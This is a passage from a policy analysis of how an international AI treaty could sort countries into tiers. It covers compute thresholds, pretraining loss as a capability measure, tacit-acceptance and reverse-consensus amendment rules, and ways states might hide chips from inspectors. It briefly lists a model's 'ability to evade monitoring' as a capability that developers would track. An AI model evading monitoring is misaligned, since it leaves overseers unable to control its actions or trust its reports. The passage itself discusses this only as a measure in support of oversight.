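| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium to high | Its own rules and computing infrastructure | India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia |
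| External-embedding | Low | A place in existing frameworks, often with borrowed rules | Pacific and Caribbean island states |

Cai and Guan avoid ranking countries because a ranking would imply that every country is chasing the leaders along the same path. They also say that a country can move between types. Their scale has no "high" level because almost no country in the Global South comes close to the United States or China across the whole range of chips, models and money.

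That last choice is striking in a Chinese study, because China has insisted for three decades of climate talks that it belongs with the developing countries. Cai and Guan treat China as one of three leading powers, with the United States and the EU, and leave it out of the classification. They do not speak for the Chinese government, but their study suggests that Chinese experts may find it easier to admit China's rank in AI than its diplomats do in climate policy.

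The typology is useful for deciding what help to offer. Kenya might want AI tools for its clinics, for example, while India might prefer its own computing centres. But the typology would be a bad basis for binding duties, because a government can quickly change its stated priorities. If a treaty gave lighter inspections to "development-first" countries, many more governments would soon claim that label, and countries would in effect be choosing their own tier.

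### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

A measure of AI capability may fit countries well when a treaty is signed but fail soon afterwards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. In industry projections that CSIS cites, Malaysia's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, which is also a doubling roughly every nine months, although not all of those data centres are for AI.

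A country with a tenth of the computing power needed for the upper tier would cross the threshold in about 30 months if its computing power doubled every nine months, because a tenfold increase takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings. Poland was in this position in January 2025, and at that pace it would have reached its cap by the middle of 2027. The UN reviews its list of least developed countries every three years. On that schedule, a country could go from a tenth of an AI threshold to above it between two reviews.

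| Starting point | Doubling every 6 months | Every 9 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the threshold | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| A tenth | 20 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| A hundredth | 40 months | 60 months | 80 months |

Smooth growth is a simplification. CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion, so a rich country could go from almost nothing to the threshold with one large order if a supplier had the chips.

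Better training methods cause a different kind of drift, because they let developers do more with the same amount of compute. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer using 10²⁴ FLOP could match the results of 10²⁵ FLOP on signing day after 25 months, and those of 10²⁶ FLOP after a little over four years. To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to lower it by two-thirds every year.

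Methods may now be improving faster. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If methods improved tenfold a year, the limit would loosen a hundredfold in two years instead of four.

Regulators sometimes want to raise a threshold instead of lowering it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise this to 10²⁶. The computation used for the largest models has been doubling about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. A threshold meant to single out the leaders has to rise as they advance, while one meant to prevent a dangerous capability has to fall as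 that capability requires less computation. Drafters therefore can't use the same number for both purposes and keep it correct for either.

The Diffusion Rule's cap had a similar problem. BIS set it as an amount of processing power, so by CSIS's calculation the allowance of 50,000 H100s would have covered only about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips. The permitted computing power would have stayed the same but become a smaller share of what the unrestricted countries had, though CSIS describes the cap as shrinking.

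### Text prediction as a yardstick

Because computation is an increasingly poor guide to capability, some developers want to measure the models themselves. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist argued for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki 2026). Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing among four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss.

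Developers measure this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Pachocki suggested they adopt common limits based partly on loss. No developer would cross a limit until it reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI systems.

OpenAI also released its own results for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. The faster rate covers less than a year, but it would already have affected a treaty with a number fixed in 2025.

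Anthropic, a rival developer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn to solve problems and write code. Developers can change the loss by altering the training recipe or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

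Kaplan's examples support the first objection well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902) but scored 12 points lower. A country whose developers specialised in reinforcement learning would therefore look weaker than it was if its capability were measured by loss.

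The second objection is more serious for a treaty than for a voluntary arrangement, because a government that wants to stay in a lower tier has a reason to make its models look worse. OpenAI and Anthropic also each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two loss curves fall but not how high they are. Inspectors would need to test all models on the same text and keep it secret, since a developer who obtained it could tune a model to score well or badly.

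Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The combination would be harder to manipulate than a single measure, but it requires access that companies guard closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic cooperated with the assessment but redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers. A government would probably be at least as reluctant to show such evidence to inspectors from a rival country.

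Tests of finished models also come late, because a country would enter the upper tier only after its developers had trained the model that qualified it. Inspectors can count chips before a training run begins.

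## Rules that move countries as their capability changes

However a treaty measures capability, its country tiers will start to go out of date soon after signing and need correcting. Under the climate convention, moving a country between lists required its consent and, in practice, that of nearly every other country. Drafters of an AI restraint agreement could avoid such decisions by attaching duties to machines instead of countries, or by including rules in the treaty for when a country changes tier.

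### Duties that follow the machines

A treaty could require inspection of every data centre above a certain size, wherever it is. A country would take on the duty when it built its first such data centre and lose it when it closed its last, so nobody would have to reclassify the country. The draft by Scher and colleagues mostly works this way, as does the plan in *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on that draft.

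Other proposals sort training runs by how much computation they use. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Tolga Bilge, under which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train them above 2.5 × 10²⁵. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Those four would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Two of the four would also ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the speed of 10,000 or 100,000 H100 chips. Inspectors can check a cluster's speed before anyone starts training on it.

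Facility rules suit inspection, registration and the cap itself, but a treaty would still have to sort countries to decide who should pay for the inspectors, who should receive help and who should vote.

### Automatic moves, averages and end dates

The simplest automatic rule moves a country to another tier when a published figure crosses a threshold. Nobody votes, and the country's government cannot refuse. The figure has to keep distinguishing countries in different tiers for as long as the treaty lasts, which the Montreal Protocol's consumption test failed to do.

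A country close to the threshold could switch repeatedly between tiers. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and a country's share over seven years is 4.6, 5.2, 4.7, 5.2, 4.6, 5.1 and 4.7 per cent. A yearly test would move it six times. Its two-year average never exceeds 4.95 per cent, so a test based on that average would keep it in the lower tier throughout, with lighter duties even in the three years when its share was above the threshold. A separate exit threshold, like those for the UN's list of least developed countries, would also prevent the repeated switching. If the exit threshold were 4 per cent, the country would move up once and stay there. It would have heavier duties in some years when its share was below 5 per cent, but that is the safer error in an AI agreement.

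Lighter duties can also have an expiry date, so that an exempt country has to win a vote to keep its exemption. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the reverse problem of when limits on AI should end. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but developers can prepare for the limits to lapse, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure. An exempt country could likewise buy chips in the years before its exemption ends.

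The rule for renewing an exemption matters as much as its expiry date. If renewal needs consensus, one objector can end every exemption. If it needs a simple majority and most members are exempt, as most are in the climate convention, the exempt members can renew it forever. Requiring a majority within each tier would avoid both outcomes.

Support can end more gradually than lighter duties can. Suppose a country receives $40 million a year in training and equipment. If it all stops at the 5 per cent threshold, growing from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent costs the country $40 million a year. If the support instead falls by $10 million for each percentage point above 5, the same growth costs $1 million a year, and the support ends only at 9 per cent.

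### Who applies the rule

Governments will trust the figures more if they don't come from a rival government. Finke considers asking a council of experts to decide when limits on AI can safely be relaxed. If the council had to judge the overall chance of catastrophe, governments might weigh the risks differently or differ in how cautious they are, and they would see its power as a loss of sovereignty. Finke therefore also considers giving the council narrower questions. Estimating a country's share of computing power is narrower still, and a government that disagreed with the estimate could at least check the calculation.

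Legislators have already delegated similar work. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act, an American executive order and a Californian bill each gave an official body the job of revising a computing threshold. The order was revoked and the bill vetoed, so only the European rule survives. Ansari notes that the AI Act has no formula to adjust its threshold automatically, so the number stays the same until officials act. An expert body that can only recommend moving a country has the same weakness, so the treaty also has to specify what happens if governments do nothing. Shipping and trade law offer two models.

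### Tacit acceptance in shipping treaties

Under the older treaties of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, usually two-thirds of governments had to accept an amendment before it took effect. IMO adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but according to its *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to enter into force. Most governments probably had no objection but never completed the paperwork.

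The 1974 version of the convention, known as SOLAS, reversed the default for its technical annexes, a method called tacit acceptance.

1. After members adopt an amendment, governments have a period to object, normally two years and never less than one.
2. The amendment fails if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
3. Otherwise it enters into force six months later.

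Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. An AI agreement could use the same procedure to move a country between tiers or lower a threshold. The tonnage rule protects countries with large fleets, and a similar rule based on AI chips might let the United States block an amendment on its own.

SOLAS's amendment rule has the same gap as the climate convention's, because it would let a country whose capability has grown refuse to move to a higher tier. An amendment binds every government "except those which have objected", according to the text published by the legal database i-law. To close the gap, drafters would have to keep the collective right to block an amendment but drop each country's right to opt out, as the Montreal Protocol does for its adjustments.

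Tacit acceptance also begins only after members have adopted an amendment. The climate convention already treats silence as acceptance at that stage, but its parties could rarely agree to adopt anything. The IMO had the same trouble with its Net-Zero Framework, which would set a global standard for ship fuel and charge ships that exceed it. Members approved a draft in April 2025 but did not adopt it when they met in October. The United States and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring explicit rather than tacit acceptance, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*.

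That would have changed the default. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by the shipping industry association BIMCO, explains that the draft's fixed dates assumed tacit acceptance. Explicit acceptance would have left the start date uncertain. Before members could vote on the procedure, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 29 states abstaining or absent, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

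IMO members again failed to adopt the framework in December 2026. Most of them backed its core design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). They agreed instead on an outline for a new text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the new text would at first set one level of fuel target rather than two, and would let companies invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into a fund. The rules would start in 2029 at the earliest.

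The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a decision made at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). That concern is reasonable because the IMO relies on its members to enforce its rules. But it means that tacit acceptance works best for changes that few governments strongly oppose, and moving a country to heavier duties is seldom one of them. An AI agreement would therefore have to include the rules for moving countries in the original treaty, so that members would not need to adopt an amendment each time.

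### Reverse consensus in trade disputes

The WTO's procedure for settling disputes almost entirely removes the adoption stage. Under its predecessor, the GATT, a ruling needed consensus, so the losing country could block it. The WTO's *A unique contribution* explains that a ruling now takes effect unless there is a consensus to reject it, so the loser can stop it only by persuading every other member, including the country that won. This rule, called reverse consensus, also applies to requests for trade sanctions against a country that ignores a ruling and to the creation of the panel that hears a case, though the accused country can block the panel once.

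Under reverse consensus, a country would move up a tier when the expert body found that it had crossed the threshold, unless all members agreed that it should not. At least one rival would nearly always want the move to go ahead, so reverse consensus is much harder to block than tacit acceptance, under which a third of governments can stop a change. It would also make mistakes hard to correct, so a country would need some way to challenge the figures.

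The WTO offered such a safeguard in its Appellate Body, a group of seven judges, but left their appointment open to an ordinary veto. Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, members decide "by consensus" unless the rules say otherwise. The United States has used this to keep the seats empty, which Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* calls a six-year blockade. A country that loses a case can still appeal, even though the body cannot hear the appeal. The WTO's *Dispute settlement* notes that some rulings remain unadopted for this reason.

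On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It argued that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and said the United States had already listed 56 examples. At the same meeting, the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs. If Brazil asks again, the United States cannot block the panel, but it could appeal a ruling against it.

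Some members have agreed to arbitrate among themselves in place of the missing appeals. An AI agreement could avoid the problem by keeping experts in office until governments replace them and applying the latest available figures if the expert body cannot meet. It could also keep the previous finding in force during an appeal.

### Two invented countries

Suppose an agreement puts any country with more than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power in its upper tier. Country C is catching up and country E is falling behind. Each average below covers the year shown and the year before it, except in year 0.

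| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's share (%) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| C's two-year average (%) | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| E's share (%) | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| E's two-year average (%) | 6 | 6 | 5.75 | 4.75 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

C should be in the upper tier from year 3, and E should leave it that year. The next table shows how many years each country spends in the wrong tier. Under self-declaration, C never declares itself capable, and E withdraws from the upper tier as soon as it can.

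| Rule | C | E |
|---|---|---|
| List frozen in year 0 | 4 years | 4 years |
| Self-declaration | 4 years | 0 |
| Automatic two-year average | 1 year | 0 |

Self-declaration halves the total number of errors compared with the frozen list, but it removes only the harmless ones, in which E stays in the upper tier too long and fills in unnecessary forms. It does not prevent C from staying in the lower tier too long, which leaves a capable country with light duties.

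The automatic rule's only error occurs in year 3, when C's average is exactly 5 per cent. If the threshold were "5 per cent or more", C would move that year and the error would disappear. A more realistic version would wait for complete figures and use the two previous years. C would then be in the wrong tier for two years and E for one. Even this version may be slow for AI, since Finke reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months to construct.

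### What a facility rule would catch

C counts as correctly placed in year 0, when it has 2 per cent of the world's computing power. If the world then has the equivalent of ten million H100s, C has 200,000. If they could all work together at full speed, they would reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour and a half. A cluster of 1,000 chips, 0.01 per cent of the world total, would need about twelve days. All three rules put C in the lower tier in year 0, so if that tier has no inspections, the prohibited run would go undetected under any of them. A facility rule with the draft's cut-off of 16 H100s would cover the cluster from the start.

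Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the risk from existing chips depends on how many are unmonitored, not on what share are. The same reasoning applies to a country whose share of computing power is falling, such as E. If the world's computing power doubled every year, E would have about 21 times as much in year 6 as in year 0, although its share had fallen from 6 to 2 per cent. The automatic rule would have moved it out of the upper tier in year 3.

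A country's share of world computing power is a reasonable basis for dividing costs, but a poor one for deciding where to inspect. Drafters could use facility rules for the duties that prevent a catastrophe and an automatic country rule for payments and votes.

### Refusal, evasion and intrusion

Powerful states may refuse to sign a treaty with automatic rules. The American record in shipping and trade supports this concern, and the draft by Scher and colleagues accommodates it by giving the United States and China vetoes. But those two countries would start in the upper tier, so a rule that promotes others would place little burden on them and would protect them from new rivals. They would object much more to a rule that lowered the cap automatically. Negotiators could therefore make moves between tiers automatic and put changes to the cap to a vote.

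Governments that expect to cross the threshold soon would be harder to persuade. If C's officials foresee a share of 10 per cent, they will ask for a threshold of 12 per cent. Governments that do not know whether they or their neighbours will rise first have more reason to accept a low threshold, which is an argument for agreeing on the rule early.

Countries could also hide or move their computing power. In year 3, C could shift a quarter of its chips to a friendly neighbour and report 4.5 per cent instead of 6. This would evade a country threshold, but a facility rule would require inspection of the chips in either place. A determined government could still build a secret site or divide its chips into clusters too small to count. Keeping 1,000 H100s in clusters of at most 16 would take 63 separate rooms, and training across so many sites is difficult. Scher and colleagues would restrict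 research that made such training easier, and would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. They reject voluntary registration alone because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

A facility rule would bring intrusive inspections to more countries, though some checks need little access. Ansari describes a proposal under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip use and issue warnings as the total approached a limit, without seeing the customer's data or code. Software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their training runs, and the cloud companies' records do not cover a government's own data centres. Light checks could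 be enough for a cooperative university, but inspectors would still need to visit a suspected secret site. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could abuse a system that centralises chips and tracks researchers.

### Commitment and the cost of success

If duties can shift, governments and companies may hesitate to commit. A legislature that ratified an automatic rule would be accepting heavier duties that might arrive years later without another vote. That would weaken democratic control, and a long notice period would only soften the problem. But a fixed rule can be more predictable than repeated negotiation. BIMCO, whose members have to pay for new shipping rules, wants to keep tacit acceptance because it sets a definite starting date.

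A country facing promotion could also leave the treaty. Finke thinks governments need a plausible way out because those without one are more likely to cheat. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, so that members have time to stay ahead if an outsider starts building a large data centre. That is shorter than the notice required by about 72 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites, and much shorter than the year in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Such a short notice period would make leaving an easy response to promotion. A treaty could limit this by applying the heavier duties during the notice period.

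Countries that graduated to a higher tier would also lose support and freedom because they had succeeded. In climate policy, the prospect of such losses discouraged countries from admitting that they had grown rich. In an AI agreement, a country that bought fewer chips to stay below the threshold would be doing roughly what the agreement was meant to achieve, provided it was not hiding other chips. Phasing out support gradually would reduce the temptation to hide chips but would not make up for the lost freedom. Governments could offer graduates something in return, such as a vote on the council without a veto.

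### Would a framework convention repeat the 1992 error?

Governments may not be ready to agree on any of these rules. They could start with a framework convention, a broad treaty that sets general duties and leaves the specifics to later agreements called protocols, as the 1992 climate convention does. Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a framework convention may be the most workable form for a global AI treaty. They think that without one, the United States and its allies might conclude one agreement and a group of developing countries led by China another.

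They also describe the main drawback, which is delay.

| Convention | Later agreement | Time between entries into force |
|---|---|---|
| Climate (1992) | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate (1992) | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biodiversity (1992) | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biodiversity (1992) | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Ozone layer (1985) | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |

Villalobos and Maas doubt that it is safe to start with vague duties on AI, because its harms may be more immediate than those of climate change or harder to repair. They therefore propose a hybrid convention that sets specific duties and verification from the start wherever governments already agree. It would also list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and could make some benefits of AI conditional on compliance.

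The climate convention also erred in 1992 by listing countries precisely while leaving their duties vague. The list was therefore ready to use when governments set binding targets in 1997. The ozone convention of 1985 had no country tiers. Governments created a lower tier two years later in the Montreal Protocol, when they knew which duties countries in that tier could delay. An AI framework convention would repeat the climate convention's mistake if it named the advanced countries now and left their duties to a later protocol.

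The convention could instead begin by registering chips and inspecting large clusters, wherever they are. These measures would help even if governments never agreed on a cap, because they would preserve the ability to impose one, which is the aim of *The Closing Window*. The convention could also set the rule for sorting countries, including the default that applies if members do nothing, and leave only the numbers to a protocol.

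Optional protocols would bring back self-declaration, since each country could join the convention and ratify only the protocols it liked. The cap and the inspections therefore belong in the convention itself or in a protocol that every member must join. A deadline for negotiating protocols may not be enough, since the climate convention set one for its second review of commitments and the review never took place. An AI convention could include provisional numbers that take effect on the deadline and stay in force until members agree on others.
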